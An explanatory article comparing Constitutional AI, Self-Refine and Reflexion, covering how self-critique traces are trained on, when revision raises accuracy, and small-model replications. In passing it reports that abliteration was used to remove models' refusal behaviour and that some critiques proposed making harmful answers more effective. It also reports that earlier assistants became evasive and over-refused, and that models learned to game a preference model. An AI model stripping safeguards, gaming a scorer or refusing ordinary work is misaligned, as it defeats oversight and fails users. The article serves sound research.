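# Training language models on self-critique and revision: Constitutional AI, Self-Refine and Reflexion compared

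## What is a critique-and-revision trace, and which parts of it can a model be trained on?

Self-critique and revision is a family of techniques for getting better answers from a language model, a program that generates text one word or word-piece at a time. The model answers, writes down what is wrong with the answer, and answers again using that criticism. Three methods are the usual reference points. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, had a model rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to drafts of text and code. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let a model retry a failed task after writing a note about the failure.

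Of the three methods, only Constitutional AI trains the model. Self-Refine and Reflexion put the text they generate back into the prompt and don't change the model's weights. Later work adapted them for training.

### How training uses text

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A critique in the prompt can improve the next answer but has no effect on the next user's conversation, while changing the weights makes an improvement last.

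Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given target texts. For each word-piece in the target, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to it, given the prompt and the target so far, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the next word-piece of the target and π is the model's probability for it. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes a known weakness of this method: the model is trained only to continue an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, errors included.

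In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers need a way to score answers, but they don't have to supply the right text. The scorer may be a verifier, meaning anything that checks an answer, such as unit tests or an answer key. Where no such check exists, developers often use a preference model, which learns to score responses from comparisons between them.

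Data are on-policy when they come from the current version of the model being trained. Answers from a different model are off-policy. Answers that the same model wrote earlier also become off-policy after enough training, because its weights have changed.

Distillation means training a model to directly give an answer that it or another model reached with extra help, extra steps or greater ability. Usually a "teacher" model supplies the answers and a "student" imitates them. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's texts as a simplified form of distillation, in which the student is trained only on the words the teacher produced, not on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible words. With self-critique, the teacher and student can be the same model, with the teacher revising its answer before the student is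 trained on it.

### The parts of a trace

A critique-and-revision trace is the full record of one attempt to improve an answer. It contains the prompt x, the first answer y₀, the critique c, the revision y₁ and sometimes a score r. Madaan and colleagues illustrate revision with a person writing an office email, and the same example works for a model. The prompt x asks for a message requesting data from a colleague. The first answer y₀ is "Send me the data ASAP". The critique c might be that this sounds like an order and lacks a greeting. The revision y₁ is then "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" If a reader prefers y₁ to y₀, that preference can serve as r.

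Not every trace has all of these. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, use "direct refinement" for going from y₀ to y₁ without a written critique. A trace can also have several rounds, with each revision becoming the next draft to criticise. In Reflexion, the text between attempts is a reflection on what went wrong, which the model writes after one attempt and keeps for the next.

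### What each part could teach

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI set out most of the options early on in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models on several tasks together, including answering a question, criticising an answer, and rewriting an answer with or without a critique. The model received all the earlier text as input, but the loss was computed only on its predictions of the target. The arrows below follow the same convention, so x, y₀ → c means that the model reads a prompt and an answer and learns to write only the critique.

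The simplest target is the revision alone, x → y₁. Constitutional AI uses it in its supervised stage, pairing the original prompt with the revision and dropping the critique. In the email case, the model would be trained on the request and the polite message, but not the curt one. If the training works, its next first draft is already polite, and it doesn't need to criticise itself in use. The extra steps are then needed only during training. However, the data contains no examples of finding a mistake, because the mistakes have been removed.

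Training on the critique, x, y₀ → c, is meant to teach the model to critique. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), the model reads a question with a proposed solution and learns to write the critique, with no extra question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Afterwards, the wording of the prompt determines whether it answers or critiques. Turning better critiques into better answers would ordinarily still require running the critique and revision steps when the model is used. Whether the training also improves first answers has to be tested. Because a fluent critique can still be unhelpful, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) scores each critique by comparing the answers refined from it with the initial one.

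A model can also be trained to produce the revision given the critique, x, y₀, c → y₁. This teaches it to act on criticism, but at inference time it still needs a critique from itself, a person or another model. It may also follow bad critiques, because if every critique in the training data is sound, nothing there teaches it to ignore a bad one. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise without a critique, x, y₀ → y₁. They included correct first answers as well as wrong ones, so that the model had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Their model writes no critique but still needs a second pass to revise its first answer.

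Training on the whole trace aims to teach a model to answer, review its answer and improve it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses traces of two attempts, separated by a standard instruction to correct any error in the first. This training helps only if the model also makes the second attempt in use. Unless the developer leaves the first answer, y₀, out of the target, a model that imitates whole traces also practises writing bad first answers. Another risk is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer at once and then leave it unchanged.

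The last option keeps both answers as a pair, with the revision y₁ (the polite email) labelled better than the first answer y₀ (the curt one). The pair can be used to raise the probability of the revision relative to the first answer, or to train a preference model. Either way, the trained model needs no critique in use. The contrast is most informative when the two texts differ in little except the improvement, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) builds its pairs to meet this condition. However, it uses GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, to revise the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the improvement comes from outside the model being trained.

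Developers rarely train a model to generate the score r. They use it to discard traces with poor revisions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### The three methods side by side

| Method | Who criticises | What outside information enters | What is kept | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | The model that wrote the answer | A written principle, drawn at random from 16, and worked examples | The revisions, as training text | Yes |
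| Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) | The model that wrote the answer | Worked examples in the prompt; nothing about whether this answer is right | Earlier drafts and critiques, in the prompt for the same task | No |
| Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues) | A language model, after an evaluator has scored the attempt | The task's responses and a score, from an answer key, hand-written rules, a language model or tests the model wrote | Usually the last one to three reflections, for further attempts | No |

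The agent in *Reflexion* improves at a task because its prompt contains advice from earlier attempts. Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement learning" in their subtitle, and their abstract says it happens "not by updating weights", so without the advice the agent is the same as before. Constitutional AI does change weights, first through supervised training and then through reinforcement learning with a preference model. For the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues train a pretrained model, which has so far only learned to predict text, rather than the model that wrote the critiques.

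The column on outside information matters as much as the one on weights. In its basic form, Self-Refine is intrinsic self-correction, which means the model revises its answer without outside information about whether it was right. On its question-answering tasks, Reflexion compared each attempt with the known correct answer, called an oracle label, and let the model try again only if the attempt had failed. Kamoi and colleagues class methods that rely on oracle labels as unrealistic, because a user who already had the correct answer would not need to ask the model. A constitutional principle falls somewhere between the two, because it describes what to look for but doesn't show whether the answer has that fault.

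### When does revision pay?

Whichever part of the trace a developer trains on, the revisions had better be improvements. Where answers are simply right or wrong, one can check this by counting. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right. The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the break rate *b* is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong. Then

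accuracy after revision = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term is the share of answers that were right and stayed right after revision, and the second is the share that revision corrected. Subtracting *p*, the accuracy before revision, gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*. Revision therefore raises accuracy only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Yang and colleagues gave the formula in 2024, calling 1 − *b* the "confidence level" and *f* the "critique score". Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that the formula is bookkeeping, not a theory of how models behave, and holds exactly for any set of questions with recorded answers from before and after revision.

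In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then critiques and revises every answer, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. Since 20% of 20 and 5% of 80 are both four, the model still has 80 right answers after 100 critiques and 100 revisions.

Improving accuracy through revision gets harder as first answers get better, mostly because there are fewer wrong answers left to fix and more right ones to break. If the break rate stays at 5%, a model that is right 75% of the time at first needs a fix rate of 15% to keep its accuracy from falling. At 90% it needs 45%, and at 95% it needs 95%. Reitich expresses the required fix rate as a multiple of the break rate, which is 3 at 75% first-answer accuracy and 19 at 95%.

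This can make a better reviser look worse. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters (weights), corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 2.7% of its right ones wrong. The smaller, with 8 billion, corrected 44.9% and made 8.3% wrong. Yet the larger model's accuracy rose only 2.0 points, from 90.7% to 92.7%, while the smaller model's rose 7.1 points, from 71.0% to 78.1%.

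Revision can lower accuracy when most of a model's first answers are right. In Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially got 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right. Revision fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) but broke 31 of the right ones (about 2.5%), a net loss of four. Many of the reasoning texts had hit a length limit, so the figures might differ with more room. On the same problems, revision broke 19.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers but still raised its accuracy by 25.5 points, because it had started at 17.4%. That starting score is suspiciously low compared with the 71.0% that Yang and colleagues found for the earlier Llama of the same size. Kamoi and colleagues warn about comparisons in which poor first answers are easy to improve, and some of the 25.5-point gain may come from this.

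Strong models may benefit less from self-correction for a second reason. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that they make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, and more of DeepSeek's errors came from how it set up the problem. The idea is plausible, and the arithmetic holds whether or not it is right, but the evidence for it is mixed. The larger of the two Llama 3 models fixed a higher share of its errors. In Zhang's GSM8K results, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation whose first answers were about 80% correct fixed 48.1% of its errors, against 35.0% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

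More rounds of revision wouldn't help either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision on a single question, assuming that each round sees only the latest answer and the two rates stay the same. The chance of a right answer approaches *f*/(*f* + *b*), whatever it was at the start. If the invented questions above are treated as all alike, this limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, which was already the model's accuracy. With the same rates, a model starting at 60% would climb towards 80% round by round, and one starting at 90% would fall towards it.

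One solution is to stop the model from changing answers that are already right. With an oracle label to identify them, *b* is zero and every fix raises the score. Reitich illustrates this with GPT-4 results that Huang and colleagues published for 200 GSM8K problems. When the model revised only the answers known to be wrong, its score rose from 191 to 195, so it must have fixed four answers and broken none. When it revised without that knowledge, its score fell to 183.

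Accuracy before and after revision doesn't show how many answers were fixed or broken. In the fall from 191 to 183, only nine answers were wrong at first, so revision could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of them (a fix rate of zero to 100%) and broken between eight and 17 others. Papers that count fixes and breaks may also count them differently. Kumar and colleagues report them as shares of all problems. Before any training in self-correction, their model fixed 4.6% and broke 15.8%, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. Dividing these shares by the 47.4% of problems that were wrong at first and the 52.6% that were right, respectively, gives a fix rate of about 10% and a break rate of 30%, which can be compared with the other rates here.

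## How does Constitutional AI produce revisions and train on them?

Revision can help most when most first answers are bad, as they are almost by design in Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues took a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful replies.

Constitutional AI grew out of a problem with human labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an earlier assistant, for which Anthropic hired crowdworkers to bait a model into harmful replies. At each turn, the workers picked the more harmful of two replies. Their choices showed what the model should avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request might look like. A flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and the trained models became evasive. At one stage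 they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline a harmful request and explain why, and they wanted to train it without any human labels of harm.

### How the model revises its answers

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a preference model trained on people's comparisons of responses. Anthropic used only comparisons of helpfulness, so the starting model tends to comply with whatever a user asks.

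The harm in its answers therefore probably comes from training that rewarded compliance, not from an inability to recognise harm. Before trying the method, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two responses, using 438 pairs that mostly concerned harm and honesty. Larger models did better, particularly when they reasoned step by step first. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose later method *Reflect* uses a similar loop, argue that models trained to follow instructions are better at spotting violations of a principle than at avoiding them in a first draft. If that is right, a model can correct a harmful answer more easily than a wrong answer in maths, where it may be unable to detect the error.

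In an example from the paper, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. A program then appends a critique request, an instruction to identify ways in which the model's last response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program then appends a revision request, an instruction to rewrite the response without any such content. In its revision, the model writes that hacking the wifi is an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

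Each "principle" in this stage is a pair of requests like these, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs, and the program draws one at random for each revision. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others cover narrower questions, such as whether the response is suitable for young children, whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have written it, or whether it shows gender bias. A few include a request for the strongest argument that the response was harmful, which encourages the model to find fault even where there is none. Bai and colleagues describe their selection as ad hoc. According to an Anthropic policy memo of April 2023, the company used a different set for its Claude models. By 2026, Anthropic was aligning those models using constitution-based documents, demonstrations of good responses and varied reinforcement learning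 tasks.

At first the model sometimes wrote a critique where the revision should go, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting, which means putting worked examples in the prompt before the real task. They used five examples in the same format, four about harm and one about overconfident claims in an answer on general relativity. In two of the five, the critique contains no objections and the revision repeats the answer word for word, so the model also has examples of leaving a good answer alone. One critique says arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned".

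A prompt with its revision has the same format as a prompt with a first answer, so the program can feed the revision back in and repeat the process. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for every prompt. Bell and colleagues' model first rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises only if a rating falls below 3, partly to save computation and partly because needless revision can make a good answer worse.

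Bai and colleagues print one full example of four rounds of critique and revision, for a prompt about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. The first answer gives tips. The first critique is that this is practical advice for committing a crime. The first revision, which makes nearly all the improvement, condemns theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique describes the new answer as "perfect", and the second revision changes only a few words. The third critique is that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which it already does, and discourage it more strongly. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision removes it.

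The program draws each principle without regard to the earlier ones, so a later round can undo what an earlier one added, and the answer doesn't steadily improve. Here the program seems to have drawn the principle about children last. If it had drawn that one third and the one about crime fourth, the final text might well have mentioned the law.

### What goes into the training data

Bai and colleagues drop the critiques and fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions alone. In the wifi example, the fine-tuning data doesn't include the recommended app.

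A model trained only on revised answers to harmful requests might learn to treat every request as suspect. To keep the model helpful, Bai and colleagues added ordinary requests to the training data, with unrevised answers from the helpful-only model.

| Part of the data | Prompts | Origin of the prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 182,831 | 42,496 by crowdworkers, 140,335 by a pretrained model imitating examples | 4 revisions | 731,324 |
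| Helpfulness | 135,296 | Crowdworkers | 2 answers, not revised | 270,592 |

The prompts in the first row are called red-team prompts because their writers play the attacker. Many are partial conversations in which the harmful request comes after several turns. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data.

The paper is inconsistent about which revisions were used for training. Its introduction refers to the "final revised responses", which would mean one per prompt, while the method section says the model was trained on revisions from all steps. The second reading is more likely, because Bai and colleagues also describe a series of models trained on revisions "up to and including" the first, second, third or fourth, which only makes sense if the earlier revisions were kept. If all four revisions were used, about 73% of the training responses were to harmful prompts, compared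 with about 40% if only the last was used.

Training on every revision gives the model four different target answers to the same prompt. Nothing marks the fourth as the most refined, so the model learns to imitate the mixture. If later revisions are better, including the earlier ones lowers the average quality of the targets, but otherwise the extra versions may still add useful variety.

This training is distillation from the helpful-only model on off-policy data. The student starts without its teacher's helpfulness training, so it has to learn helpfulness from the 270,592 ordinary answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) still uses the core of the recipe, fine-tuning a Mistral model for one epoch on prompts and revised answers.

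### Did the revisions get better?

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions before evaluating any model trained on them. They used three preference models, each with 52 billion parameters. One was trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness and one on both. If one response scores Δ points above another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), so a one-point lead corresponds to 73%.

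On red-team prompts, the harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The fall is unsurprising, because even a well-explained refusal gives someone who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi less of what they asked for. It doesn't show that revision would worsen answers to ordinary requests, because the model never revised any of those.

The later rises are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt" because preference models become less calibrated at high scores. When a response already scores well, a still higher score is a poor guide to whether people would like it more.

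Their evidence comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which found that its preference model agreed with people's choices less often than it did overall when both responses in a pair scored highly. Some of this drop is to be expected, since two good responses are harder to tell apart. In a second experiment, Anthropic split its comparisons into halves, trained a preference model on each, and used one of the two as the reward for reinforcement learning. Early in training, the two preference models gave the language model's responses similar scores, but later the one not used as the reward gave lower scores. This result is more worrying, because the language model had learned to get higher scores from one preference model in ways that didn't carry over to the other.

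The paper attributes this to a lack of data on very good responses. The harmlessness data was bound to lack such responses, because crowdworkers had picked the worse reply each time. Newer preference models have a similar weakness. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), scores tracked the win rates assigned by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, but less closely once the scores passed about 0.8.

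None of this casts much doubt on the first revision. It starts from a plainly harmful answer, and when Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that it almost always removed most of the harm. They write only that later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, and that this was less obvious on inspection. The evidence for rounds two to four is therefore mainly scores in the range where the scorer is least reliable. Comparing the models trained on one, two, three and four revisions would have been a better test, but Bai and colleagues give no separate results for the four models, although they trained them all. Others have since run the loop on newer models. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Statutory AI* (2026), four rounds without any training cut the models' measured vulnerability by at least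 42 percentage points.

The number of principles did not significantly affect the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues still kept all 16, arguing that more principles produce more varied revisions, which should help in the reinforcement learning stage. It is unclear whether they had evidence for this. They describe the gain in variety as a finding in a figure caption, but as an expectation they hadn't studied quantitatively in the main text.

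Later work also suggests that a constitution can be short. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced it to a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that this was enough to make the largest dialogue models harmless, though more detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one Llama-3-8B model with 58 of Anthropic's principles and another with 15, selected to overlap as little as possible. The model with 15 was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (0.679 against 0.580). It also refused fewer harmless requests and was only slightly worse on a test of misuse (0.688 against 0.700). However, Kyrychenko and colleagues used the principles to choose between existing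 responses, not to revise them, so their result fits the finding of Bai and colleagues but does not test it directly.

### Did the trained model get better?

Supervised training on the revisions produces a model called SL-CAI. To compare it with other models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two models replied at every turn and the workers chose the reply they preferred. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models, then used them to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. If a model leads another by 100 points, its replies should be preferred about 64% of the time.

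SL-CAI was more harmless than the helpful-only model that generated its training data, but less harmless than a model trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than both of these models. It was more helpful and more harmless than the untuned pretrained model.

Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. That probably lowered the score of the model trained on human harmlessness labels, which was prone to canned refusals, but it still scored higher than SL-CAI. On this evidence, imitating revisions is a weaker way to make a model harmless than RLHF with human labels. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using revisions instead of labels, because only the RLHF model was trained with reinforcement learning.

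The second stage of Constitutional AI is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human judges of harm. SL-CAI generates two responses to each red-team prompt. Another model, usually a pretrained one, receives both responses and a principle from a second list of 16, such as a request to choose the less harmful response, and must answer (A) or (B). The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for further training of SL-CAI. The resulting models were significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both RLHF models, and were almost never evasive. Too much of this training made them preachy, and most of their replies to red-team prompts then included stock phrases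 such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The second stage, reinforcement learning, involves no critique or revision, although the policy memo describes self-critique and revision as something that "can be framed as" RLAIF. The revisions affect this stage only by changing the model it starts from. Reinforcement learning can reward a good response only if the model sometimes writes one, and a model that nearly always complies with harmful requests will seldom produce a reasoned refusal. Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of the supervised stage is to shift the model's responses in the right direction so that reinforcement learning needs less searching.

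It is not known how much the revisions affect the final models, because every RLAIF run in the paper starts from SL-CAI. The revisions may not be necessary. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the procedure of Kundu and colleagues as a simplified version of Constitutional AI without revisions, and it also produced harmless assistants. Revisions could still shorten training, which was Bai and colleagues' aim.

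### Are the critiques necessary?

The critiques never enter the training data, so Bai and colleagues tested whether writing them improves the revisions. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, they had models of various sizes revise responses without critiquing them first. They then compared the harmlessness scores of these direct revisions with those of critiqued revisions.

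For small models, the critiqued revisions scored better. For large ones, there was no noticeable difference according to the main text, but the critiqued revisions were "always slightly better" according to the figure caption. Both can be true if the gap is tiny. When Bai and colleagues read critiques from the 52-billion-parameter model, they found some reasonable, but many inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the first answers. In the grocery-store example, for instance, the first critique includes a strained complaint that stealing cheap items like sweets and gum can harm lower-income communities, but the revision simply advises against theft.

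A likely reason is that the revision request already contains most of what a critique would supply. In the wifi example, the critique request and the revision request list the same kinds of harm, so even without a critique, the model is told to remove anything dangerous or illegal. That instruction is enough when an answer openly helps with a crime. A critique should matter more when the fault is hard to find, but crowdworkers wrote these prompts to bait a model into obvious harm, so they probably produce few such cases.

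Six months earlier, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published experiments on summaries that also suggest an ordinary, unselected critique adds little to a large model's revisions. Revisions written with a critique appeared to beat those written without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

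The two papers disagree about small models. The small models tested by Saunders and colleagues gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and did exceptionally badly when revising in response to a critique. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a similar result on a task that looks much easier, deleting up to three named offensive words from a sentence. Of the GPT-3 models tested, only those with 175 billion parameters managed this more than a negligible share of the time.

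The scoring may partly explain how critiques helped Anthropic's small models, when even its largest had only 52 billion parameters. The word-deletion test counted a revision as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly, whereas a harmlessness score goes up for anything that sounds less harmful. A critique that dwells on danger and illegality might push a small model towards disapproving text, whether or not the model could act on the specific criticism. This is a guess that the ablation can't confirm. A fair test would be to replace the real critique with one about an unrelated harm.

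The calibration problem also affects the ablation. If larger models write revisions that score higher, as one would expect, their revisions fall in the range where the preference model is worst at telling good responses apart. "No noticeable difference" could then mean that critiques don't help, or that they help in ways the preference model can't detect. Human comparisons would have been more informative, but Bai and colleagues don't report any for direct revisions.

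Despite this result, the researchers used critiqued revisions for the rest of the paper, arguing that critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and may help it uncover subtler harms. The second claim is plausible but untested. As for transparency, if large models revise about equally well without a critique, and often revise well after an inaccurate one, then the critique does not reliably explain why the revision came out as it did. Users also don't see the critique, because the trained model has learned to write only the revision. Developers can read the critiques when they check the training data, but producing them required generating 731,324 additional texts.

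The paper doesn't show whether writing critiques before revisions produced a better model. Bai and colleagues don't report a model trained on direct revisions, which are written without critiques, in either the main text or the appendices. Their ablation compares the scores of the two sets of revisions, but similar scores don't guarantee that training on them would produce similar models. One set might be more repetitive or contain more of the rare revisions that leave serious harm in place, and average scores would hide both differences. To find out, they would have had to fine-tune a second model on the direct revisions and have crowdworkers compare it with SL-CAI.

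## Does training on constitutional revisions work in other models?

Bai and colleagues used Anthropic's models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025, other researchers tried constitutional critique and revision on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of them trained a model on the revisions, with mixed results, while others only prompted models to write revisions. In 2026, Anthropic used a very different kind of prompt and found clearer evidence that training on revised answers helps.

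### A replication on Llama 3-8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Meta's Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's published data and used Anthropic's principles to criticise and revise each answer. Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the questions, each paired with its final revised answer.

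For the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each question twice and GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, chose the less harmful answer according to a principle. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o had no clear preference and used about 5,000 of the rest for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate preference model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

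−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference copy of it, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the reference copy does.

The final model was clearly less harmful than the instruction-tuned model Zhang started from. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. That is a drop of 29 percentage points, or 40.8% of the original rate. (The abstract attributes this result to MT-Bench, but the results table names HEx-PHI.)

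Zhang measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which a language model marks replies to two-part tasks out of 10. The average fell from 6.05 to 5.46, or 9.8%. Most of the drop came from the second reply, where scores fell from 5.28 to 4.28, while scores for the first fell only from 6.84 to 6.63. Zhang suggests that the model lost marks by declining toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and maths, and a model that had only become too cautious would probably have scored noticeably lower on both replies.

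A more likely cause is what Zhang calls model collapse. Some of the final model's answers ended in several near-identical farewells, each wishing the user a great day with a smiley. If the first reply ends like this, the second has to continue from it. Zhang traced the repetition to the training data, where many revisions contained repeated emojis. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of everything in the target text, so the model learned to repeat them as well as to give the improved answers.

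"Model collapse" usually means the decay of models trained repeatedly on generated text. Zhang trained the model on its own revisions only once, and the fault looks more like imitation of bad data. Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property that appears only in larger models, but testing a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on uncleaned data can't establish that. Zhang proposes having another model, such as GPT-3.5, clean the revisions before training, but didn't test this. A few lines of ordinary code might be enough to remove the repeated emojis.

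Another, simpler possibility is that the model lost helpfulness because its training data had no answers to ordinary requests. Bai and colleagues added such answers to theirs, but Zhang doesn't describe doing so.

It is also unclear how much the revisions contributed to the gain in harmlessness, because Zhang reports scores only for the final model, after DPO on GPT-4o's choices, and not for the model trained on revisions alone. An example from the paper suggests that both stages had problems. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective over the years, and the model begins a list with John Dillinger. The critique finds nothing offensive but objects that the question hints at admiration for robbers, and the revision replaces the history with remarks about the severity of crime. This seems to make a harmless answer worse. In the second stage, GPT-4o had to choose between a reply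 explaining that robbery is a serious crime and an apology that the question would take too much research. It chose the apology, which is the kind of evasion that Bai and colleagues wanted to get rid of.

### Revisions that keep the harm

A method that trains on revisions depends on the model finding the harm in its own answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* tested that step in four models by prompting alone, without training on the revisions. The models were Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama 3.1-8B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All four already had safety training, so the researchers first used "abliteration", which suppresses a direction in a model's internal activity linked to refusing. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them once.

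The two Llama-based models, Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek distillation, reduced harm the most, and the DeepSeek distillation eliminated it in several of the six categories of request. Gemma and Qwen improved much less. Most of their failures came at the critique step, where they didn't notice that the answer was harmful. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often spotted the problem but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place. The DeepSeek distillation failed in both ways.

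Training on such revisions could make a model worse. A model trained on Llama's failures would learn to give dangerous instructions with a disclaimer, and one trained on the worst of the Gemma and Qwen critiques might become more harmful. Dropping the critiques from the training data, as Constitutional AI does, wouldn't help because the revisions themselves are harmful, so someone would have to filter them before training.

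It's hard to say whether Gemma and Qwen are poor self-critics by nature, because abliteration damaged them more. On a test of judging whether everyday actions are wrong, Qwen fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it almost always answered "no". Llama 3.1 fell only from 60.2% to 59.4%. Qwen could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice safety test, though. The DeepSeek distillation, the best reviser, had the lowest score of the four abliterated models in six of that test's seven categories. So how well a model recognises harm in a list of options is a poor guide to whether it will find harm in its own answer. This complicates the argument by Bell and colleagues that models are better at spotting violations than at avoiding them, since how well a model spots violations seems to depend a good deal on how it is asked.

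The wording of the prompts may therefore matter more for small models than it did for Anthropic's large ones. In Anthropic's procedure, the revision request repeats the list of harms, so a revision can succeed even if the critique is useless. In *Beyond Preferences*, the critique must list the required changes, and the reviser must improve the answer using only that critique, though the prompt also tells it to refuse unsafe requests. A critique that misses the harm would do more damage here than in Anthropic's procedure. The same prompt forbids the reviser to mention the initial answer, which is sensible because the revision will be used as training text and future users will never see the draft.

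The principles also affect how well revision works. *Statutory AI* compared revisions guided by constitutional principles with revisions guided by legal norms, again without training on the revisions. For one model, two language-model judges rated 14.5% and 19.2% of the answers unsafe after constitutional revision, but 3.6% and 9.4% after legal revision.

### Does Anthropic still train on revisions?

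In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants, whereas the previous constitution was a list of separate principles. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to generate several kinds of training data: texts that help it learn the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Ranking responses resembles the second stage of Constitutional AI, but the announcement doesn't mention critique or revision.

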